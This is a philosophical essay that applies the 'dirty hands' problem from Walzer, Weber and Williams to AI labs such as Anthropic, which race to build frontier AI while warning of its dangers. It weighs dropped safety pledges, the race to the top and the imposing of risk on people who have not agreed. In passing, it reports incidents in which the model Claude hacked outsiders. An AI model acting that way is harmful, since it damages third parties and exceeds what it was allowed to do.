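# The dirty hands problem for safety-motivated organizations racing to build AI

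## What dirty hands are, and how an AI lab can get them

In moral and political philosophy, the problem of dirty hands concerns people who do a real moral wrong because it seems necessary to secure a great good or avert a great evil. Philosophers have mainly discussed it in relation to politicians and wartime leaders, but it also bears on safety-motivated labs, which are companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and say that a main reason they exist is to reduce its danger. The founders of these labs feared the technology and chose to build it anyway. To stay among the leaders, the labs have weakened pledges, sped up their work and taken money they once had doubts about. The idea of dirty hands helps separate the question of whether they did wrong from the question of whether they should have done it anyway.

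The name comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader boasts of having dirty hands up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. The American political theorist Walzer (1973) answered no in *Political Action* and developed his answer through two invented cases.

In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising the next four years of school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss, who controls a district's votes. The candidate hates the idea and puts off his aides when they raise it. He may have better reasons than squeamishness. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may suspect that his own career tempts him more than the cause does. He may fear that making such deals now will leave him unable to achieve the campaign's goals later. Or he may simply think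 the deal is dishonest. Walzer supposes that the rest of us, seeing what is at stake, will hope he makes the deal anyway, and will want him in particular to make it because he has these scruples.

The other case concerns a politician who has already won power. He took office on a promise to end a colonial war, and he goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels. Terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, set to explode within twenty-four hours. His officials ask him to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. He gives the order, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so often and angrily during his campaign.

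Both men do something wrong, even though they may be doing what they ought to do. Walzer insists that they are guilty, and that feeling bad is not enough. St. Augustine wrote of a soldier who grieves at having to kill in a just war, but Augustine thought the killing was sad and not a sin, whereas Walzer thinks the politician who orders torture has committed a moral crime. He illustrates the difference with a firing squad. Officers commonly load some of the rifles with blanks, so that no member of the squad knows whether he fired a live round. If the execution is rightful, this spares innocent men a feeling they have no reason to have. But suppose one of the squad believes the victim is innocent and takes part for some overriding political reason. If he seriously believes it, the blanks can't comfort him, because he knows he is guilty whatever was in his rifle. Philosophers use the term "moral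 residue" for the guilt, debt or duty to make amends that remains after a justified wrong.

Many philosophers think the idea of dirty hands is incoherent, since it seems to make one act both wrong and not wrong. Kai Nielsen called it "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*). He held that a person facing two evils should choose the lesser, and that someone who does so may feel guilty without being guilty. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, largely agree. They treat a rule against torture as a summary of what has worked out well in the past, so they think a leader who breaks it in the rare case where doing so does more good has made a hard decision correctly. Absolutists avoid the puzzle by holding that nobody may ever torture, so nobody ought to get their hands dirty in this way.

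Walzer's reply to the utilitarians starts from how people defend themselves. People who break a serious rule for a good reason tend to excuse the act, which admits a fault, and at the same time justify it, which denies one. Hamlet does this when he says he must be cruel only to be kind. Such people behave as if the rule still stood. A utilitarian can answer that this is only evidence about how people talk, and that they are muddled. But some utilitarians want leaders to keep feeling guilty, because guilt makes them slow to break good rules. That is hard to sustain, since a leader who comes to believe that his guilt is only useful will probably stop feeling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways to state the idea of dirty hands without contradiction. Some necessity outside morality may occasionally override it, or one part of morality, such as respect for rights, may conflict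 with another, such as concern for consequences.

Some cases resemble dirty hands but are not. A candidate who buys votes to enrich himself does wrong without serving any great good. Other choices hurt people without wronging them. In the encyclopedia's example, a party leader holds a coalition together by giving a ministry to a competent ally from another party instead of a colleague with better credentials. The colleague is disappointed and the leader may be sorry, but he has done nothing immoral. Jennifer Rubenstein has described a harder case, in which armed factions exploit the food and medicine that aid agencies provide, so that staying in a refugee camp prolongs the fighting and leaving abandons hungry people. She calls the agencies' hands "spattered" because other people's actions dirtied them. An AI lab could say the same if a rival misused its published safety research, but it could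 hardly say so about a model it had trained and sold itself.

Hypocrisy is easy to confuse with dirty hands, since in both a person acts against a principle he has professed. But the hypocrite either never held the principle or hides that he has broken it. Walzer writes that a man who was "a politician and nothing else" would pretend that his hands were clean.

Philosophers have not settled how much must be at stake. In 1973, Walzer thought an important election was enough. By 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed dirty hands only when a community's survival was in danger. Leaders of AI labs talk about the survival of humanity, but many of the things the labs have done to keep their place in the race look more like the deal in Walzer's 1973 example, where a candidate trades school construction contracts for a ward boss's support.

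### Weber's two ethics

The German sociologist Max Weber described the underlying conflict half a century before Walzer, in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich in January 1919, during a revolution. He contrasted two maxims that can guide a person's conduct. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction (his English translators wrote "ethic of ultimate ends") acts rightly by his principles and does not answer for the results. Weber's example is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, who is unmoved by proof that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and worsen the oppression of his own class. If harm follows, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or the God who made them stupid. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of what he does. He has to take people's average failings into account, and he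 may not shift onto them any consequence he could have foreseen.

An engineer who refuses on principle to build dangerous AI, whatever the consequences, acts on the ethic of conviction. One who builds it because a less careful rival would otherwise build it first appeals to the ethic of responsibility. But that ethic also makes her answerable for the other foreseeable results of building, including how rivals respond to a new competitor and investors' demands for a return, so appealing to it does not settle whether she should build.

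Weber warned against equating the ethic of conviction with irresponsibility, or the ethic of responsibility with "unprincipled opportunism." He also thought that counting consequences yields no formula, because no ethics can establish when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. He was scathing about the revolutionary socialists who preferred several more years of war followed by revolution to an immediate peace without one. In his judgment, the most they could expect from the revolution was a capitalist economy stripped of its feudal remnants. He also observed that people who preach against violence often end up calling for one last violent act to abolish violence, much as officers told their men before every offensive that it would be the last.

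This contrast is too stark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who accept absolute prohibitions still care about consequences where the prohibitions don't apply, and that people who reject them can care about more than consequences. Weber softened the contrast at the end of the lecture, saying he found it immensely moving when a mature person who feels responsible for consequences with heart and soul reaches a point where he says "Here I stand; I can do no other." In such a person, Weber thought, the two ethics supplement each other. By that standard, the head of a lab who invokes responsibility needs some point at which he would stop.

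### Who the labs are

The heads of three leading labs began by talking about the dangers of AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London company DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century," and worried that large companies and governments might start an arms race once they began to panic in secret. TIME reports that he used to bring up the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a human can, to see how people reacted. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create a safety and ethics review board, according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. This is evidence of a founder's fears more than of DeepMind's purpose. The other two labs put their purpose in writing. OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit, said that human-level AI could "damage society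 if built or used incorrectly," and wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman, one of its founders, listed dangers including an AGI pursuing goals that its operator had specified badly and malicious people taking control of one. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2021 to start Anthropic partly because he thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety.

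In AI, the frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the few labs that build them. The race is the competition among those labs, and among the countries that host them, to reach each new level of capability first. It gives every lab a reason to move faster than it would without rivals. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that "competitive races" could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. Amodei's phrase "race to the top" refers instead to his claim that a careful lab at the frontier pushes its rivals towards better safety practice.

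Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety research needed frontier models, and that this forced a difficult trade-off. The company had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Amodei has since spoken more bluntly about companies whose business model conflicts with their values. "Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant," he said, in a line Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as a headline. He meant it as a warning about choosing a business model, but it is also close to what the ward boss tells the candidate.

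### Five kinds of compromise

A compromise here is an act or omission that a lab's own stated principles count against, but that the lab commits to keep its position or influence. Most examples below come from a list of nine complaints that Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, made against Anthropic in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list with Amodei's reply.

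- Advancing capabilities: Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.
- Weakening a pledge: the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on which safeguards its models need, dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own.
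- Taking money or customers: OpenAI, which began as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," was planning by July 2026 to sell shares to the public.
- Shading the truth: Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back.
- Lobbying for weaker rules: Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

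An act on this list is a case of dirty hands only if it wrongs somebody, for instance by deceiving them or exposing them to a danger they had no say in. Some of the acts may not meet that condition. A lab may rewrite a policy because it has learned the policy was bad, and a false statement to Congress may be an honest mistake. The draft bill was stronger than its main rival in some respects, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, and weaker in others.

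Amodei did not plead dirty hands in his reply. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he treated four of the nine complaints, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, as ordinary business. He defended two more, the changes to the RSP and a weaker compliance document alongside it, as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the other three better, namely the letter, the draft bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". In that summary, he never says what Walzer's politician would have to say, that an act was wrong and that he would do it again. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also listed nine of his own decisions that had cost the company money for the sake of safety, including holding back a model called Mythos for four months and refusing to sell to firms under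 Chinese control. The list is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy but a weaker one to a charge of wrongdoing, because on Walzer's account a good deed elsewhere does not cancel a wrong.

Accelerating capabilities fits the pattern best. In September 2026 Amodei said that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gained even a year or two for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Six weeks later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that United States law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve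 AI, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. Amodei thus holds that the industry's pace is dangerous while running a company that adds to it. His defense depends on whether it would do any good for Anthropic to slow down alone.

### Where the comparison with politicians is loose

Walzer gave three reasons why people single out politicians when other entrepreneurs also hustle and lie. Politicians claim to act in our name while also serving themselves, they rule over us, and they use violence or the threat of it. AI labs match this only in part. Their founders say they act for humanity, but they hold no public office, and they neither govern nor use force. Like politicians, though, they take chances that put other people in danger, for what they say is the general good. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors in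 its own filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

A lab can get dirty hands even though its leaders hold no public office. Walzer allowed that people can get their hands dirty in private life, and sometimes should. But a private company lacks one of the politician's defenses, that his office obliges him to put the safety of the people he serves ahead of his own innocence. Walzer also thought that most of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. The labs' founders gave up that right, as the candidate in his example did when he decided to run.

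Profit complicates the comparison, but it still holds. Politicians also gain power and glory, and Walzer's candidate already doubts his own motives. An AI executive has more reason to doubt his, given the sums involved. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, has $131 billion of it on hand, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Investors are paying the company to stay at the frontier, which it also does for the sake of safety, and an outsider, or the executive himself, may be unable to tell which reason led to the decision.

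Walzer wrote about one man who gives an order and carries the guilt for it, whereas a lab's executives, engineers, directors and investors all take part in its compromises. Responsibility is less spread out at Anthropic than at most companies of its size. The founders hold a special class of share, and Mowshowitz concludes that it will let them largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that takes over once enough founders have left.

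## The case for building at the frontier in order to make AI safer

Safety-motivated labs have a carefully reasoned argument for building the technology their founders feared. Anthropic's leaders have explained it most fully, and this section presents its strongest version.

1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not any one careful company abstains.
2. How dangerous it will be depends partly on the choices of the people who build it.
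3. Researchers need the most capable models to work out how to make such systems safe.
4. Rival companies and governments pay more attention to a leader than to a laggard or an outside critic.
5. So a careful company should build at the frontier and accept what it costs to stay there.

The first four claims are empirical. The fifth is a moral conclusion, which also assumes that the safety a careful lab adds outweighs the danger of adding another strong competitor, and that the lab is justified in accepting harms that fall partly on other people. Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet," reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

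### Why abstaining seemed pointless

In *Core views on AI safety*, its 2023 statement of strategy, Anthropic forecast rapid AI progress because the computation used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Some of the company's founders had helped to show, in research on scaling laws, that more computation makes models predictably better. Training a model still cost far less than a big scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend more. The company wrote that it might prefer this progress to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for."

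In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable." In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers," while building it too fast would be reckless. He described Anthropic's course as a middle way.

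A trend in computing does not show what would happen if one of the leading companies withdrew, because those companies produce the trend. Anthropic's founders, for example, contributed to the rapid progress they had forecast. By the company's account, the team that worked out the scaling laws went on, partly because of those results, to lead the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model.

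The claim that builders' choices matter is easier to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developer adds and how it tests them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can understand its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built systems are likely to be among the best defenses against badly built ones.

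These two claims are in tension. For the argument to work, a lab's absence must do little to slow the field, yet its contribution to safety must be hard to replace. Both can be true of a company that trails its rivals in capabilities but is more cautious than they are. It is harder for a company at the very front to meet both conditions. Amodei acknowledges that although a leader can do more to pull others upward, "being ahead also accelerates the field."

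### Why safety research might need frontier models

In 2023, Anthropic gave several reasons why small models were not enough for safety research. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, because the models that worry them most do not exist yet. Finally, the company expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

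Amodei used similar reasoning in 2026 to explain why a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive in many ways, so working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which is partly why he now wants the industry to slow down.

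All this supports having access to frontier models, but it gives a lab no reason to be first and little reason to sell what it builds. Anthropic at first acted on something close to this narrower view. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that the company delayed the release by about six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to "kick off a race." When it released Claude, it explained that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. It also argued that a lab needs practice building the latest safety research into real systems, which is a reason to have products but not to have the best ones.

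### The race to the top

The case for leading rather than keeping up depends on influence. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss how the company's actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its safety work. He added that it did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate.

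Amodei answers the complaint about other labs with his theory of the race to the top. A careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and rivals who want those people have to match the practices. Its public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it. The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence here is his own recollection, and a rival can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

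Anthropic designed the RSP partly to work in this way. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped that the policy would force it to build safeguards before launching new models, that rivals would copy the policy, and that a model reaching a danger threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By the company's own assessment, the policy did lead it to develop stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, but the thresholds did not produce the agreement about risk that the company had hoped for.

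Leading AI developers may also have more influence on governments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's RSP, observes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that lawmakers find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what nobody does yet. He adds that the leader of a race can most credibly offer a draw, since nobody can suspect it of wanting to stop because it is losing. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed, but lists among the arguments in its favor that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

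How much a company may sacrifice to lead depends on how much influence it would lose by coming second. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that the strategy only works at the frontier. His actual words in October 2026, which Mowshowitz reprints, were milder. He said the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. In a footnote the following month, Amodei added that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. On this milder version, a lab that falls to second place loses only some of its influence. Avoiding that loss may justify a real sacrifice, but it can't justify doing whatever it takes to stay first.

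CA23 instead interprets Anthropic's conduct as a race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, at which point it plans to pause and use its lead for alignment research. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The difference matters because a lead can set an example throughout the race, but it is worthless as extra time for research until the company pauses to use it.

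### Earlier versions at OpenAI and DeepMind

The argument predates Anthropic. In 2015, OpenAI's founders assumed that someone would lead AI development and that it mattered who. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

DeepMind's founders left less on record. Shane Legg's fear of an arms race is close to the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. Google's promise of an ethics board suggests that someone thought the terms of building it would matter, but neither the fear nor the promise amounts to an argument that a careful lab should lead.

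OpenAI's version of the argument is awkward for Anthropic. Amodei told the CFR audience that OpenAI too had begun by claiming it would build the technology in the right way, and he called the years since he left almost a "side-by-side experiment." But anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the same argument to start another lab, and each new lab adds a competitor to the race. To break the pattern, Anthropic has to remain more careful than OpenAI, which its founders left, under commercial pressures much like those OpenAI faced. Whether it can is the question about incentives that Matuschak thought the 2023 essay had skipped.

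### Karnofsky's case against binding commitments

A company can stay at the frontier more easily if it has not promised to pause. Early versions of the RSP contained a pledge to pause training or deployment if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, after Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. In 2023 he had worked with METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of policies like the RSP. His defense of the new version presents his own views, not the company's.

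Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment "a double-edged sword" because it makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, but also harder to do the right thing if the company foresaw its circumstances badly. His main example is Anthropic's old policy, which people generally took to imply that once models reached certain levels of ability, the company would have to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such defenses in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it almost as severely. Anthropic cites a report from the research organization RAND that describes the highest standard of protection as "currently not possible." The pledge would therefore have forced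 a long pause, which Karnofsky thinks would be a mistake unless the other developers paused too.

He also thinks the pledge was distorting the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not believe this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

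The rest of his case depends on what he calls the "grey zone," in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince other people that it is high. Anthropic was already in this zone in May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a randomized controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says more testing may not help, because its models pass most of the quick tests, which proves little either way, and laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies end. Karnofsky expects the company to be in this position "for a long time" before it can prove that its systems are dangerous.

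A lab that stopped alone in the grey zone would have no proof of danger. Karnofsky thinks most people would see it as "crying wolf," and that its competitors would be encouraged and probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. He rejects the common picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like all of them to slow down but none can trust the others to do it. Frontier Voices quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, making a similar point to TIME. He said the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

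METR's original proposal allowed a company to keep scaling if its rivals' recklessness left it no better choice, provided it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. This admission would have been close to the confession Walzer wants from his politician. Karnofsky now expects that such an announcement would alarm nobody, and that other developers would conclude they could drop a pledge as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy early and explain why.

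Karnofsky does accept some blame on Anthropic's behalf. The RSP always allowed for revision, he writes, but people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause alone if it had to, "and Anthropic is responsible for that." A commenter under the post reported that employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company, and called the change a meaningful breach of a promise. Karnofsky regrets the impression but says he is excited about the change. But if people relied on that impression when deciding to join or trust Anthropic, the company may have wronged them even if its new policy is better.

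His argument is also in tension with the 2023 essay. Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it, and the company's job would be to prove this and sound the alarm. Because such a world might look reassuring until very late, the company said it would act as though it might be in one unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. A lab in the grey zone lacks that evidence. In 2023 Anthropic treated this lack of evidence as a reason for caution, while Karnofsky treats it as a reason to expect that a lone pause would fail to persuade anyone. The two views are compatible only while the lab can implement the safeguards that caution requires, as Anthropic could in May 2025.

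### How far the argument meets Weber's standard

Karnofsky reasons much as Weber's ethic of responsibility requires. He asks what a pledge will bring about, given the rivals and governments that actually exist, and he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain." He also takes people's average failings into account. He warns that employees who find a safeguard unreasonable will follow its letter but not its spirit, and that burdensome rules with little benefit may turn people against safety work in general.

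But the people who make the decisions have average failings too. Karnofsky calls it "fair as far as it goes" to worry that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, and his own evidence strengthens that worry. If Anthropic's staff felt pressure to play down a model's abilities when a pause was at stake, its executives will feel the same pressure when they decide case by case whether to pause.

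Weber also asked for a sense of proportion, the ability to take in reality calmly and keep some distance from things, other people and oneself. This is difficult for the builders because they see commercial success as a means to safety. In a footnote, Karnofsky rejects the attitude that business needs have almost no value compared with reducing risk, since a company that took it would not be competitive and other developers would not copy its practices. He may well be right, but if revenue counts as a contribution to safety, an executive can find a safety argument for almost any profitable decision and will struggle to tell when the company's compromises have gone too far.

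The builders say they would stop under some conditions. Anthropic says so in its pessimistic scenario, and Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could become the right choice, and not only because of its consequences. He has a private document on the circumstances that would call for such a pause. Outsiders still can't tell what evidence would be enough. Karnofsky has "very low confidence" that he could write down reliable conditions, because so much would depend on the politics of the moment and on who found the evidence convincing. OpenAI was more definite on one point in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first and to help that rival instead.

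People outside a lab can't hold it to a limit they have never seen and can only watch what it does, though Weber, who distrusted formulas, would probably not have insisted on a published threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported one example at the end of November. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The delay shows that Anthropic will give up some time for safety, but because it plans to resume in January, it has not yet had to decide what would make it refuse to train a model at all.

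## The case for refusing to take part

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) described George, a young chemist who cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. The older chemist wants George to take the job partly because he is alarmed about this other man.

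Safety-motivated labs make much the same argument when they say that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people had better build it. Williams disagrees with the utilitarian, who would think it obvious that George should take the job.

### Responsibility and integrity

If only outcomes matter, a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams calls this "negative responsibility." It implies that if George declines and the keener man develops worse weapons, George must answer for them too. Williams objects that this leaves out the other man, who has intentions of his own. In his second case, Jim, a traveler in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills the other one, but if Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill them all. The deaths would be an outcome of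 Jim's refusal, but Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. If Jim refused and the captain said this left him no alternative, Williams writes, the captain "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase." By the same reasoning, an AI lab doesn't make its rivals reckless by staying out of the race, and it can't say they forced it to join.

Williams's other objection concerns integrity. People build their lives around some of their commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be such a commitment. The utilitarian asks him to treat it as one satisfaction among many and to give it up when acting against it would have better consequences, even though that depends partly on another man's plans. Williams thinks this alienates a person from his own actions. George's reluctance expresses a belief that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

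This defense weakens as more lives come to depend on the choice. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, though not obviously so. He also says that George's wife has some reason to care about her husband's integrity, while the captives rightly have no interest in Jim's. If a lab's decisions affect whether everyone lives, the public is in the captives' position, and a researcher who stays out only to preserve her own integrity can't expect them to be grateful.

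### Where a lab differs from George's laboratory

George's case fits a researcher better than a founder. A researcher who fills a vacancy at a lab may, like George, keep out someone worse, but a founder creates a new lab with its own staff and investors. George would also slow the research, because he would do it with less zeal than the other man. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier can't work reluctantly, so it may speed up what its founders fear.

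The case for refusing depends heavily on the job. Someone skilled at making models more capable adds to the danger in a way that someone who tests safeguards may not. Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 and went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Most safety researchers also don't oppose AI the way George opposes chemical weapons. Many want its benefits and have built their careers around making it safe, and for them integrity may require joining a lab.

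Williams concedes that his examples leave things out. George's limits the alternatives, and Jim's excludes any question about how he got into the situation. A worried researcher can work on regulation or study safety outside the labs. Unlike Jim, who came upon his situation by accident, the founders chose to enter the race, and some of them had helped to start it. Williams also doubts that George's choice would influence anyone, since his position isn't public enough, though he grants that people tend to think they may do what someone else has already done. The founders of AI labs are public figures, and other people may well take their choices as permission.

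### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed

A moral constraint forbids an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. One such constraint forbids exposing other people to a serious risk of death without their agreement. It is limited to serious risks because drivers impose small risks on strangers every day, under public rules and for a benefit that nearly everyone shares. People inside the labs describe much larger risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. That figure covers AI from every developer, and Anthropic's contribution is unknown.

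A defender of the labs will reply that these people are already at risk. Two commenters argued over this on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion under *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of short posts by a critic of Anthropic. The opponent of building argued that racing to build a technology that could kill everyone breaks a basic moral rule, no matter who else is racing. In the opponent's example, an assassin plans to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other, and you still may not do it. The defender, who did not endorse everything Anthropic had done, compared the careful lab to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The opponent answered that operating without the patient's consent is wrong even when it improves the odds of survival.

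The defender then pointed out that ordinary morality already makes exceptions, for instance in war, and proposed another for cases where disaster may well happen anyway. In those cases, someone may act in a way that adds some new danger if, after allowing for bias and overconfidence, they still expect to make disaster less likely overall. The defender agreed that a builder would be highly reckless to continue if they were the only one who could cause extinction and could end the danger by stopping.

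This exception makes an absolute ban hard to defend. The people a careful lab endangers never agreed to its rivals' risks either, and if the lab lowers each person's chance of dying, each has a reason to want it to exist. But they can have a reason to agree without having agreed. In Williams's story the captives beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, which is much of why killing one of them seems defensible. The public has not begged any lab to build superhuman AI. The exception also applies only if the lab lowers the total risk, and so far the lab itself has been the main judge of that. The constraint therefore weakens from a ban to a heavy burden of proof on the builder.

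A commenter in Samin's thread predicts that most people would not be placated to hear that other companies were already endangering everyone and that Anthropic added relatively little to the danger. The prediction is probably right, but people could be angry at a lab that had in fact made them safer.

The opponent thought building might be only "morally murky" if the builder loudly announced that it was making a potential doomsday machine, told the public to shut the whole industry down, and lobbied hard for that to happen. The defender took this as an admission that good enough consequences could justify building. Another commenter said that such an announcement is more like a request for consent, because society would know what the company was doing and could stop it. The defender found this reasonable but doubted that governments reliably act on what an informed public wants.

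### Complicity

People can share the blame for a wrong they commit together even when none of them was indispensable. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that the gang knew other drivers. The opponent on LessWrong drew a much harsher comparison, with a senior official in a party that commits genocide. The official may have worked in another department, done only paperwork and never much wanted the killing, but is still responsible. The opponent also argued that the existence of two such parties wouldn't make it right to found a third with wiser people in charge. The defender was comfortable with founding the third party if that made genocide less likely.

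A person who helps build the technology can be complicit even if a rival would have built it anyway, because complicity depends on her part in the wrong, not on the difference that part makes. But if a rival would build it anyway, there is still a question of how much taking no part should count while other people remain in danger. An engineer who quits ends her own participation, but the danger may be just as great afterward. If she could have reduced it by staying, the people at risk would have preferred that she stay.

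The argument also works only if building is wrong to begin with. If a careful lab lowers the total risk, its engineers are taking part in something closer to a rescue. Complicity can extend a lab's guilt to its staff and investors, but a separate argument is needed to show that the lab is guilty.

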